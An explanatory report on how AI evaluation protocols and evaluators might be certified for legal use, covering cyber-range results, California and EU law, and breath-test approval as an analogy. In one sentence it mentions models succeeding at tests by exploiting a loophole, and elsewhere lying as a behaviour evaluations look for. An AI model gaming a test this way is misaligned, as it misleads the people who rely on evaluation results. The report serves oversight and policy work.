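# Certification of AI evaluation protocols and evaluators for regulatory use

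## What an AI evaluation protocol is, and what it means to certify one

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do, or how it behaves, under conditions the tester sets. Evaluators typically give the system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Some evaluations measure a capability, such as skill at hacking or biology, and others look for unwanted behaviour, such as lying. Developers use the results to decide whether a model is fit for release. Laws now also attach consequences to the results, so someone has to decide whose tests count and who may run them. Certifying an evaluation protocol or an evaluator, as people loosely use the phrase, means deciding this officially and in advance.

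Lawmakers have mostly left open what counts as an AI evaluation protocol. El Filali and Bedar (2026) note in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" but gives little guidance on what that entails. They think the lack of detail is deliberate, because detailed rules about a fast-moving technique soon go out of date.

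### The parts of a protocol

In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published results from Zero Energy, a cyber range (a simulated company network that a model tries to break into). According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two OpenAI models in the title succeeded in every completed run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt.

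Those results come from a particular protocol. *Best Practice*, by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, defines an evaluation protocol as "the full set of operational procedures carried out during an evaluation". The Network's members are nine countries and the European Union. The table lists the main parts of the protocol for Zero Energy, with details from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) and Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes, and evaluators use them to measure its effort.

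| Part | Zero Energy |
|---|---|
| Task | Gain control of the Windows machines in the research zone of a fictional company, with no route in that the designers planted on purpose |
| Starting position | A machine with network access and no login credentials |
| Defences | Automated protection on each machine; no security team, human or AI, to respond |
| Model settings | Cyber safeguards off |
| Tools and help | A Linux system for security testing; the objective and no further hints; no internet |
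| Effort | For GPT-6.2 Astra, a median of 73.1 million tokens, 15.4 hours and $168 per run |
| Number of runs | 12 for each Astra model |
| Scoring | Success if the model recovers the stored, scrambled password of the zone's built-in administrator account |
| Reporting | Successes as a share of completed runs |

For regulatory use, a protocol also needs a pass mark, which is the score at which a legal consequence follows. Once there is a pass mark, even minor rules, such as how to count interrupted runs, can affect the legal outcome. An infrastructure fault cut short one of GPT-6 Astra's 12 runs, and that run was excluded, so the model scored 11 out of 11. If the protocol had counted the interrupted run as a failure, the score would have been 92%.

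AISI meant the models to start outside the network and break in, but a misconfigured router let them pose as machines already inside it and reach protected services directly. They still had no credentials. The result is therefore evidence about what the models can do once inside, but much weaker evidence that they can break in. AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately in the next version.

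Effort has the best-measured influence. For AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the institute and Irregular, a private company that tests models' hacking skills, each reran some of their own tasks with far larger budgets than usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success rose by roughly the same number of percentage points with each doubling of the budget, which gives a simple formula:

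S(B) ≈ S(B₀) + k · log₂(B / B₀)

Here S is the success rate, B the token budget, B₀ a smaller reference budget and k the gain per doubling. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. That increase in budget is about 4.6 doublings, so k is about 5.4 points. If a law set its threshold at 20%, the same model would fall under the law when tested with more than roughly 14 million tokens, but not with less.

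No standard correction can fix this, because the effect differs from test to test. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised the token budget on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, from the customary 1 million to 10 million. Scores rose by about 12 percentage points on average, though the gain varied widely between models and the sample held only 12 problems. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, nearly doubling the budget added 0.3 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, letting models resubmit answers added 9 points when they got no feedback on correctness and 25 points when the evaluator told them whether each answer was right.

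The scoring method can change the size of the gap between two models. Before Zero Energy, AISI's main range was The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a weakly defended network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that this Anthropic model finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The runner-up, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. The comparison is 30% against zero when scored by finished attacks, but 69% against 50% when scored by average steps completed. The number of runs also affects the result. If a model's true chance of finishing is 30%, a protocol with only five runs will record no success about one time in six (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17).

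Elicitation is the effort an evaluator makes, with prompts, tools, fine-tuning and time, to bring out what a model can do. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biology capabilities, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra before its release, NPR reported, while AEF-1, a voluntary standard among evaluators, calls for 20 or more in many cases. Elicitation is also hard to standardize. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to score every model's outputs in the same way, but to adapt prompts and settings to the model when measuring its capabilities. A protocol that fixes every prompt would give a regulator comparable results but might understate what a new model can do. Leaving the prompts to the evaluator's skill may reveal more, but the result then depends on who ran the test.

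### What an authority could approve

Suppose an official has two reports on GPT-6 Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concluded that the capabilities it observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". AISI found that the same model beat a hardened network in every completed run. Both may be right, since the evaluators used different targets and nobody has set a standard definition of "hardened". To prevent such conflicts, the official could approve any of several things, but approving one does little to guarantee the others.

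The narrowest thing to certify is the set of test items, such as the questions or the simulated network. That leaves the budget, the number of runs and the scoring to whoever runs the test, and those choices moved the figures above. Approving the whole protocol closes most of that gap. It would not have caught the router fault in Zero Energy, though, because the written design was sound and the set-up departed from it. Catching that kind of fault takes a competent evaluator. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, concluded that independent evaluations in the form of audits need criteria for both the audit and the auditor.

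"Evaluator" can mean a person or an organisation, and certification checks different things for each. A person needs the skill to read a model's logs and notice when it succeeded by exploiting a loophole. An organisation needs secure computers, enough staff and time, and some independence from the company whose model it tests. A skilled person can work for a compromised organisation, and sound organisations sometimes employ unskilled people.

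The last thing that can be certified is the AI system itself, which is probably what most people picture when they hear "certified AI". Such a certificate covers only the version tested, even if later versions keep the same name. AISI tested two successive versions of Claude Mythos Preview. The earlier one could not complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial control systems. McFadyen and colleagues note that the later one was the first model to solve both ranges from end to end. A certificate for the earlier version would therefore have been a poor guide to what the later one could do.

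*A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) divides this work among several groups. Governments write the law, standards organisations write the standards and assessment procedures, academics and industry build the tools and metrics, and developers and auditors run the certification. Under this division, no single body is in a position to vouch for the whole process from law to certificate.

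Officials and companies use several words for recognition, and the differences have legal weight.

Certification is a formal statement by an independent body that a product, process or person meets set requirements. For example, the organic label on a bag of carrots means that a certifier has inspected the farm against written rules.

Accreditation is a formal finding that a laboratory, tester or certifying body is competent to do a defined scope of work. For example, a laboratory that checks tap water may be accredited to test for lead but not for pesticides. Its accreditation is not a finding about the quality of the water it tests.

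Designation is a government's decision to give an organisation a legal role, which differs from a judgement of the organisation's quality. In the United States, for example, the American College of Surgeons verifies that a hospital has the staff and equipment for severe injuries, but the state or local government designates the hospital as a trauma centre.

Registration only puts a name on an official list. A new café in England, for example, must register with the local council, which cannot refuse, so registration is not evidence that the café's kitchen is safe.

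A protocol could receive a certificate from a private body and still have no legal effect. To have legal effect, it needs approval, which is an authorised body's decision to accept results from a named version of the protocol for a stated regulatory use.

### What the result is for

That definition includes the stated use because the same result can be enough for one purpose and useless for another. El Filali and Bedar describe a similar idea in the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on AI, which ties the credibility of evidence to its "context of use".

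How probable a danger must be to justify acting depends on the harm each possible error would do. Let p be the probability, given the test result, that a model has a dangerous capability. Let m be the harm of wrongly doing nothing, and c the harm of wrongly acting. Acting has the lower expected harm when p × m is greater than (1 − p) × c, that is, when p is greater than c / (c + m). If wrongly doing nothing would do 99 times as much harm as wrongly acting, the threshold is 1%. If both errors would do equal harm, it is 50%. If wrongly acting would do nine times as much harm, it is 90%. Real cases don't come with exact numbers, but the ordering of these thresholds is fairly robust.

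Triggering a duty takes relatively little evidence when the duty is light, such as a report to a regulator or a further round of tests. OpenAI's internal rules already work this way, though they lack the force of law. They define a "Critical" level of cyber capability, which a model reaches if, for example, it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule that level out. Failing to rule out a danger is a weak finding, but it can be enough to justify a precaution. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts after US and UK government evaluators gave it initial network access, TechInformed reported, and one success is enough to show that the model can do it.

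The problem is reversed when a developer uses a result to show compliance. The developer offers it as evidence that a capability is absent or a safeguard works, and a weak test produces that evidence most easily. Ten failures at a small budget are little evidence of what would happen at a large one. A result used this way needs proof of serious elicitation. It also needs validation, meaning evidence that the method measures what it is meant to measure with a known error rate.

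In a lawsuit, an evaluation result is one piece of evidence among many. A civil claimant must usually show that a claim is more likely true than not, and the other side can hire an expert to attack the protocol. Much depends on how closely the test matches the disputed event. Suppose a company sued OpenAI over a break-in and relied on Zero Energy. The defence would quote Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports his warning that the results do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation and are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. The claimant would reply that Haigh also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

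A penalty or a shutdown order needs the strongest evidence, because the state is acting against a party that did not choose the test, the loss may be large, and a wrong order is hard to undo. The party needs the full logs, the exact version of the protocol and a fair chance to rerun it. Weaker evidence can justify a short emergency halt, because the authority can lift it within days, which makes c smaller.

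### Why forensic tests are the comparison

A forensic test is a scientific measurement used to settle a question of fact for a court or another authority, such as how much alcohol is in a driver's breath, whether DNA from a stain matches a suspect, or whether an employee's urine contains a banned drug. Like an AI evaluation used for regulation, it has a written procedure, an operator, a cut-off and a result that has to stand up when someone's liberty or livelihood depends on it. Courts and agencies have argued for decades over which methods to accept, whom to trust with them and what to do about old results when a method changes, leaving a long record of rules and failures. No other field offers as close a match with as much history. The match is imperfect because AI models change within months, while ethanol is the same molecule every year, so the record is a better guide to procedure than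 to measurement.

An authority could approve an AI evaluation's protocol, its evaluator, or its individual result. A breath test has a counterpart to each: a type of instrument with its method, the officer who operates it, and a single reading that a defendant can dispute. One view is that the authority should approve the protocol, so that a result counts when a competent evaluator has followed a named version of it. Another is that the authority should approve the evaluator and trust them to choose the methods, which change too fast for rules to specify. Others would approve neither in advance and leave the regulator or court that receives a result to judge it when somebody relies on it.

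## What laws require of AI evaluators and test methods in late 2026

California is the first US state to regulate who may carry out AI audits, according to a law-firm summary on Mondaq. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the state's two AI audit laws on September 9, 2026. AB 1405 creates a public register of auditors. SB 813 creates a higher, optional status, called independent verification organisation (IVO), for auditors with demonstrated expertise in AI risk. Both laws let auditors choose the test method, and neither requires AI companies to hire an auditor. The largest developers' binding duties currently come from an earlier law, SB 53.

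### Developers that test themselves

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties. Coverage doesn't depend on test scores, so a model can't cross the legal threshold at one token budget and stay under it at another. But computing power is only a rough measure of danger, and a smaller model that is good at hacking could fall outside the law.

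A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks and takes account of national and international standards. Before it releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a report on the model's capabilities, limitations and safety assessment results. Every three months, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from its internal use of its models.

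The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish these documents, makes materially false statements about its compliance or fails to report incidents. These penalties don't cover choosing a weak test, so a developer that ran a hacking evaluation on a tiny budget and described it accurately would have met its duty to report.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, defends this arrangement as a way to gather evidence while the technology is still changing quickly. Companies hold most of the expertise, so they design the safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies check the claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. The report concludes that California will have to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem. Companies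 now have detailed duties to disclose, but the state has few qualified people to check what they disclose, and the September laws are meant to supply them.

### The register under AB 1405

From January 1, 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the Government Operations Agency (text reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405*, 2026). An auditor registers by sending the agency its contact details, the California laws under which it audits, any accreditations it holds, a short description of its services and a standard operating procedure. The procedure must refer to any standards the auditor applies and describe the basis for any claims it makes about the "accuracy, reliability, or validity of its protocols".

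This is the closest either law comes to a validation rule, and it is weak. An auditor must describe the basis for any claims it makes about validity, but it doesn't have to make any. The Act does not provide for the agency or anyone else to check whether that basis is sound. Auditors may also redact trade secrets, which could include the details an outside expert would need to judge the method.

A registered auditor must follow widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist, and must keep its evidence for at least ten years. Its report must list the limits of the audit, including anything within its scope that the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in access. The agency can remove an auditor from its register for breaking the rules, after giving it notice and a chance to fix the problem.

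A licensed accountant or accounting firm counts as meeting the Act's reporting and independence rules if it follows its own profession's standards. Those standards require competence for the work in hand, but a licence is not evidence that its holder can tell whether a tester made a serious effort to draw out a model's abilities.

The statute gives the agency until January 1, 2029 to open the register. Nine days after signing it, California Governor Newsom issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which moved the deadline up to December 1, 2027. The order does not change the ban on unregistered audits, so registration will be optional for the register's first 13 months.

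### Designation under SB 813

Both laws define a covered AI audit more narrowly than the name suggests. The final text of SB 813, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), defines it as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An earlier draft defined it as an audit of whether an AI system meets minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. Under the final definition, an auditor examines how a company manages its model and might never test the model directly.

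Running the Zero Energy cyber range would therefore probably not be a covered audit in itself. It might form part of one if a developer promised such a test in its SB 53 framework and the auditor checked that the test took place. An IVO may well test frontier models before release. The enacted text does not make this the core of an IVO's job, although The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) described the bill as a framework for organisations that can do such testing.

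An auditor applies to the Government Operations Agency to become an IVO. Newsom's order requires the agency to publish its criteria by May 1, 2027, eight months before the statutory deadline. The agency must at least consider whether the applicant can assess AI risks, employs people with enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. It must also set up procedures for suspending or ending a designation, for instance after a misleading audit report or a lapse in cybersecurity.

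Applicants have to list the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use, but the agency rules only on the organisation. It never declares that a result from a particular benchmark counts for a particular purpose.

Under SB 813, an independent verification organisation (IVO) does not need permission to replace a test. Suppose the agency designates an IVO in June 2027, and in August the IVO replaces its main test of hacking ability. The IVO must submit an annual report that summarises its methods and any changes to its application, but the first report is due no sooner than 12 months after designation. By then it may have used the new test on several models. If the IVO has also joined the AB 1405 register, it must send an update within 90 days of any change that makes its published information materially inaccurate, but this notice also comes after the change.

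SB 813 does not require companies to hire an IVO. California's SB 1119, which Newsom signed on September 10, does require independent child-safety audits for operators of companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*.

### What an audit is worth in court

SB 813 was originally a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep patient records. Legislators replaced its contents with a scheme for AI, and over successive versions they reduced what a developer would gain from taking part.

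In the first AI version, the Attorney General would have designated private bodies, called multistakeholder regulatory organisations, to certify models. A developer whose model was certified at the time of an injury would have had an affirmative defence, meaning that proof of the certificate could defeat the claim. A later version weakened this to a rebuttable presumption, under which the court would have assumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise.

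The enacted law does much less. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, provided the audit followed a standard identified under the law. A jury can therefore consider the audit and still find against the developer. Mondaq's summary calls the exact meaning unclear and suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

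The wording makes the fact that an audit took place relevant, whatever the audit found. A claimant could therefore presumably use it to bring in an audit that had warned the developer about the fault that caused the harm. The sentence also does not mention IVOs, so on its face an audit to the same standard by an ordinary registered auditor would be just as relevant.

The sentence does depend on a standard "identified" under the law. The agency must identify and consider existing standards when it draws up its criteria for IVOs, and it must review those criteria regularly. If it identifies a standard for AI audits, that may give the standard some weight in court. This is as close as California comes to approving a method, and it would happen almost as a by-product of writing the criteria. The law does not require the agency to give a date or version number for the standards it identifies,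 or to announce when one no longer counts.

According to a California Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have had a state commission develop two standards for assessing AI systems, a "minimum compliance standard" and an "advanced safety standard". The advanced standard would have included criteria for assessing a system's safety, security and robustness in operation. The enacted law drops that duty and instead has the agency consult working groups and draw on standards that others have written.

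### The order and the November recommendations

Besides moving the deadlines, Newsom's order told the agency to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws by November 16. One idea was to have independent verification organizations (IVOs) work inside the laboratories of all large developers. Another was to require independent verification of the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies file under SB 53, following "standards determined to be adequate by an independent verification organization". Under that wording, an approved evaluator would also decide which methods are adequate, and it would be unlikely to reject its own.

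The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on November 18 and recommends moving some of that power to the state. According to the Governor of California's summary, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), its main proposals are that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and that companies undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Most of these recommendations would need new legislation.

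A state standard still has to be turned into a test method. Suppose the standard barred companies from releasing any model able to take over a hardened network without human help. Someone would have to choose the network, the token budget, the number of runs and the pass mark. AISI and Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra against different targets, and both could have claimed to be applying that standard. If California lets licensed IVOs turn its standards into test procedures, it will have approved the standards and the testers but not the procedures. This would matter most for shutdown orders, because a company facing one would have strong reason to challenge the procedure.

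### Voluntary testing at the federal level

The federal government relies mainly on agreements that companies can refuse. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that evaluates AI systems, works through "voluntary agreements" with developers and concentrates on national security risks (Hatheway, 2026, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*). In May 2026, the White House was considering a review of new models before release, and one option was to put intelligence and cybersecurity officials in charge. Even under that option, a bad result would not necessarily have stopped a release. Hatheway objected that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight.

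In September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House document of voluntary commitments. They pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices, NPR reported. Evaluators have no uniform rules to follow, so a company could keep this promise by hiring either a future California IVO or a firm that no authority has examined.

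Many of the people who would be subject to such rules want them written. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September supporting standards for independent evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Nearly 30 countries have supported a joint statement calling for independent evaluations. Jerry McNerney, the state senator who wrote SB 813, has urged governments and AI companies to set up standards committees, which suggests he considers his own law unfinished.

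### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider must evaluate the model using "standardised protocols and tools", which El Filali and Bedar found were explained in little detail. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

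The Act refers to "standardised" protocols but does not list any or name a body to approve them. Until harmonised standards (a type of official European technical standard) are available, providers can rely on a code of practice to show that they comply. Under the code, signatories in many cases bring in qualified outside evaluators, whom they choose themselves.

Article 92 lets the European Commission, through its AI Office, evaluate a general-purpose model itself. It can do so when the documents a provider has supplied are not enough to establish compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, for example after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, and can appoint outside experts to run the tests. They must have relevant expertise and be independent of any AI provider.

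Here a public authority picks the tester and oversees the method case by case. The Act leaves the detailed arrangements, including how the Commission selects experts, to an implementing regulation. The consequences are also more serious than any now in force in California, since the Commission can require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model and can fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

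For high-risk AI systems, Europe uses the system of checks it already has for products such as lifts and medical devices. A notified body is an organisation that a member state has assessed and authorised to check products before they go on sale. Providers of most high-risk systems on the Act's own list, including hiring software, check their own compliance. Notified bodies check only some biometric systems and AI inside products that already need an outside check. These high-risk duties do not apply yet.

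### Who approves what

The table sets out the main regimes side by side.

| Regime | Who must undergo testing | Who may test | Who approves the tester | Who approves the method | Legal effect of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | The developer | Nobody | Nobody | The developer must publish it; large developers risk penalties for false statements |
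| California AB 1405 | Nobody | Registered auditors only, from 2029 | The state lists auditors without endorsing them | Nobody; auditors describe their own | None of its own |
| California SB 813 | Nobody | IVOs, alongside other auditors | Government Operations Agency | Nobody; applicants list theirs | An audit is relevant in court but not conclusive |
| California's November 2026 proposals | All AI companies | Independent verifiers | Probably the state, through SB 813 | The state would set baseline standards | Not settled |
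| CAISI agreements | Developers that agree | Federal staff | Nobody outside government | Nobody outside government | None automatically |
| White House document | Six signatories, voluntarily | An outside auditor or evaluator | Nobody | Nobody | None |
| EU Article 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk | The provider, often with outside evaluators | Nobody | Nobody so far | Evidence of compliance |
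| EU Article 92 | Any general-purpose model the Commission selects | The Commission or its appointed experts | The Commission | The Commission, case by case | Can lead to restrictions or fines |
| EU high-risk systems | Providers of listed systems and products | The provider or a notified body | Member states, for notified bodies | Harmonised standards, once available | A condition of sale |

Governments that have acted have usually regulated who does the testing. California will designate independent verification organisations (IVOs) and list auditors, EU member states authorise notified bodies, and the European Commission appoints its own experts. No authority in these regimes has approved a named version of an AI evaluation protocol for a stated use. The EU's harmonised standards and California's proposed baseline standards may come closer to this, depending on how detailed they are.

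One likely reason is that a good laboratory tends to stay good for years, while a hard test can become easy between two versions of the same model, as Cooling Tower did. An agency with a small staff can examine an organisation's people and finances every few years, but would struggle to re-examine every benchmark each time a new model came out.

The drawback is that two approved evaluators can test the same model and reach opposite conclusions while both follow the rules. This does little harm while results are used mostly in published reports, but it becomes a serious problem once a result can lead to a model being shut down. The Commission already has powers of that kind.

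## The case for approving the test protocol

Supporters of protocol approval want a public authority to keep a list of evaluation protocols, each with a version number, an effective date and a stated use. A result would count for that use only if the evaluator had run the listed version as written. AISI and Irregular could still test GPT-6 Astra against any network they chose, but an official deciding whether a legal duty applied would consider only results from the listed protocol.

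### What a public list would change

A list of approved protocols would give two companies the same legal treatment if their models were equally good at hacking. Otherwise, the evaluator's choice of token budget can determine how a company is treated, as it would for the model that crosses a 20% threshold only above 14 million tokens. An authority that wrote the budget into the protocol would make that choice once, publicly, for every company.

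An approved list also makes it harder for a developer to pick a lenient method. Suppose a model would exceed the legal threshold on 70% of the protocols that a reasonable expert might choose. If the authority has picked one of them, the developer has a 30% chance of a favourable result. If the developer can try three and submit the best, and the results are independent, its chance rises to 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Real protocols overlap, which would lower that figure, but a developer knows its model well and can guess which tests will give a favourable result.

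Developers would gain predictability. A company that knows the tasks, the budget and the pass mark a year ahead can run the protocol during training and plan its safeguards around the result. Under California's SB 53, a company picks its own test and can't be sure that a jury won't later find it too weak. Evaluators would gain some protection. If the protocol required 20 days of work and a developer offered four, the evaluator could point to the rule and refuse.

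In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) support much of the case for approving test protocols, because an evaluator can perfectly apply a method that can't support the claim. They want a standards-setting body to define approved testing methods, reporting templates and acceptable ways of handling uncertainty. Validation institutions, such as academic laboratories or national measurement institutes, would study the methods and share their test materials. Evaluators would have to disclose when no validated method exists for a question. Kalkar and colleagues also want an oversight body, which need not be part of government, to designate evaluators, so the list of approved methods would add to the approval of evaluators rather than replace it.

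An earlier proposal concerns the EU. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, a working paper on general-purpose AI (GPAI), suggested a body of independent researchers attached to one of the AI Act's expert groups. The taskforce would describe experiments that could demonstrate each systemic risk, and would publish updated standards about every twelve months, or sooner if someone raised a well-founded alert. It would promote four qualities:

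- Internal validity, meaning that a result is true of the test setting and does not come from a flaw in the method.
- External validity, meaning that the result is a fair guide to behaviour outside the test.
- Reproducibility, meaning that the same data, code and conditions give consistent results.
- Portability, meaning that different organisations can run the evaluation on their own equipment.

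These would be standards for doing evaluations well, such as rules on sample sizes and elicitation, not a list of named protocols with legal effect. Paskov and colleagues also warn that extra procedures could deter new evaluators when skilled people are scarce, and that the existence of standards could persuade officials that someone has the risks under control.

### How a breath-test instrument gains approval

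Police and employers have relied on official lists of breath-alcohol instruments for decades. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal road-safety agency, sets performance requirements for several types of device in its *Model Specifications*. Its Conforming Products Lists name the devices that have passed its tests. One list covers evidential instruments, which are accurate enough for their readings to serve as evidence.

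NHTSA keeps its specifications for breath alcohol testers separate from its list of approved devices. Its *Highway Safety Programs; Conforming Products List of Evidential Breath Alcohol Measurement Devices* (2017) updated the list but still used specifications dated September 1993. NHTSA could therefore add new products for 24 years without anyone reconsidering what makes a good breath test.

The list gets much of its force from other rules that refer to it. According to the Department of Transportation's *NHTSA Updates the Conforming Products List for Evidential Breath Testing Devices*, only listed devices may be used in the department's alcohol testing programme. An employer may screen a worker with a listed screening or evidential device, but must confirm a positive result with an evidential one. Some listed instruments do not meet the programme's requirements and are marked with an asterisk,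 according to *Drug and Alcohol Testing*, a guide from the compliance publisher J. J. Keller.

Britain goes further and includes the approval requirement in its drink-driving law. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, police can require a suspect to give two specimens of breath for analysis by a device "of a type approved by the Secretary of State". The Home Office's *A Guide to Type Approval Procedures for Evidential Breath Alcohol Analysis Instruments* (2013) describes how a device gets that approval.

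The manufacturer applies in writing, and if the instrument looks promising, two or more police forces try it out. The manufacturer can then improve it before laboratory testing. The manufacturer pays for all the laboratory work and arranges the tests of chemical and physical interference at accredited facilities, but the Home Office nominates the laboratory that tests accuracy and software. That laboratory uses three instruments on loan.

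For the accuracy test, the laboratory uses the instrument to measure nine gases of known strength, from zero to 200 micrograms (µg) of alcohol per 100 millilitres, 20 times each. All 180 readings must fall within a fixed error, which is ±2 µg at the legal limit of 35 µg. An instrument that exceeded the permitted error in 1% of readings would pass only about one time in six (0.99¹⁸⁰ ≈ 0.16). The laboratory repeats some measurements after four hours and after two months to detect drift. It also supervises a trial in which volunteers who have been drinking rinse their mouths with dilute alcohol, to see whether the instrument detects the contamination.

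Before approval, the manufacturer agrees in writing not to change the instrument without the Secretary of State's consent. It hands over the source code or places it in escrow, and supplies an identical instrument on which the laboratory can test later modifications.

The guide also sets the procedure for each breath test. The instrument clears itself with clean air and checks its calibration against a reference at the legal limit, where it must read between 32.0 and 37.9 µg. It then analyses two separate breaths, clearing itself in between, and checks its calibration again before printing the results. The two readings must agree to within 15% of the lower one or 5 µg, whichever is greater. Readings of 38 and 43 are a valid pair, and the prosecution uses the 38, but readings of 38 and 44 differ by more than the permitted 5.7.

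Operators cannot easily skip the six-monthly service, because the instrument stops working if the service is more than 28 days overdue. The printout shows the software version and has a space for the operator's name and signature. American states write their own rules on operators, repeat samples and calibration for the same purposes.

### What a court may presume

Approval saves the prosecution from proving the science of breath testing in every case. English courts presume that an approved device is reliable, and a defendant who disputes this must bring evidence. In *Director of Public Prosecutions v Memery* (2002), as summarised by the London Criminal Courts Solicitors' Association, judges held that the Crown Court could not review the approval. They reasoned that Parliament could not have meant to let every defendant contest the approval, and that a defendant could always challenge an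 individual reading.

The presumption depends on the police having used the device properly. In a 2003 case that LCCSA also summarises, the court applied an older test that required the analysis to follow the device's operating procedures.

Software changes are harder, because an instrument can keep its name while its contents change. In *Richardson v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2003), a driver lost his appeal after arguing that the device used to test him lacked approval. The approval order named an Intoximeter EC/IR with a particular gas system and software version UK 5.23. Mr Justice Stanley Burnton said that a device with a "significantly different version" would not be approved, but that many modifications would make no difference. The question was whether the order's description still applied to the device.

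The court took the same approach in *Breckon v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2007). The Home Office's guide called for an automatic valve to switch between gas cylinders, but the instrument had a manual one. This did not matter because the approval order did not mention the guide. Manufacturers needed room to make sensible modifications without seeking new approval each time, according to LCCSA's *Clive Martin Breckon v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2007). But if a change takes a device outside its approved description, *Kemsley v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2004) treats its readings as inadmissible, even if the device performs as well as an approved one.

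Ministers have signed new approvals for larger changes. Version 5.40 of the Intoximeter's software received its own approval in *The Breath Analysis Devices Approval (Scotland) 2014*, and in 2020 the Home Office separately approved another make of instrument with a modified gas system.

The burden of showing that a change matters falls on the defendant. In *Fearnley v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2005), the court presumed that the device was running the approved software because the driver had offered no evidence that it wasn't. This burden can be hard to meet. In *R (Coxon) v Manchester City Magistrates Court* (2010), police had tested Coxon on an instrument connected to a computer system that took over its keyboard. His expert, who had helped to approve earlier instruments, said that the connection "might or might not" affect the reading. He did not know whether anyone had tested that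 combination with the latest software. The trial judge called this speculation and convicted Coxon.

In AI cases, the same presumption would affect some litigants very differently from others. A developer fighting a shutdown order has the model, the logs and the engineers, and could rerun the protocol within days. Someone suing over harm from a model would, like Coxon, suspect a fault but be unable to look for it. A law that adopts the presumption therefore needs to give claimants access to the logs as well.

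The presumption also protects an approval that should never have been granted. LCCSA reports a 2001 case in which a device had failed to meet Home Office standards in tests for mouth alcohol. The court ruled that this failure did not entitle magistrates to treat the device as unreliable in every respect, and that general doubts should be raised with the Secretary of State. This works only if the Secretary of State acts on such doubts, and later failures of breath-testing programmes give some reason for caution.

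EU product law has a more flexible version. European standards bodies draft a harmonised standard at the Commission's request. Once the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, a product that meets the standard has a "presumption of conformity" with the legal requirements the standard covers. The AI Act extends this to high-risk systems and general-purpose models. Providers don't have to follow the standard, but those that follow neither it nor an approved code of practice must show the Commission that their own method is adequate.

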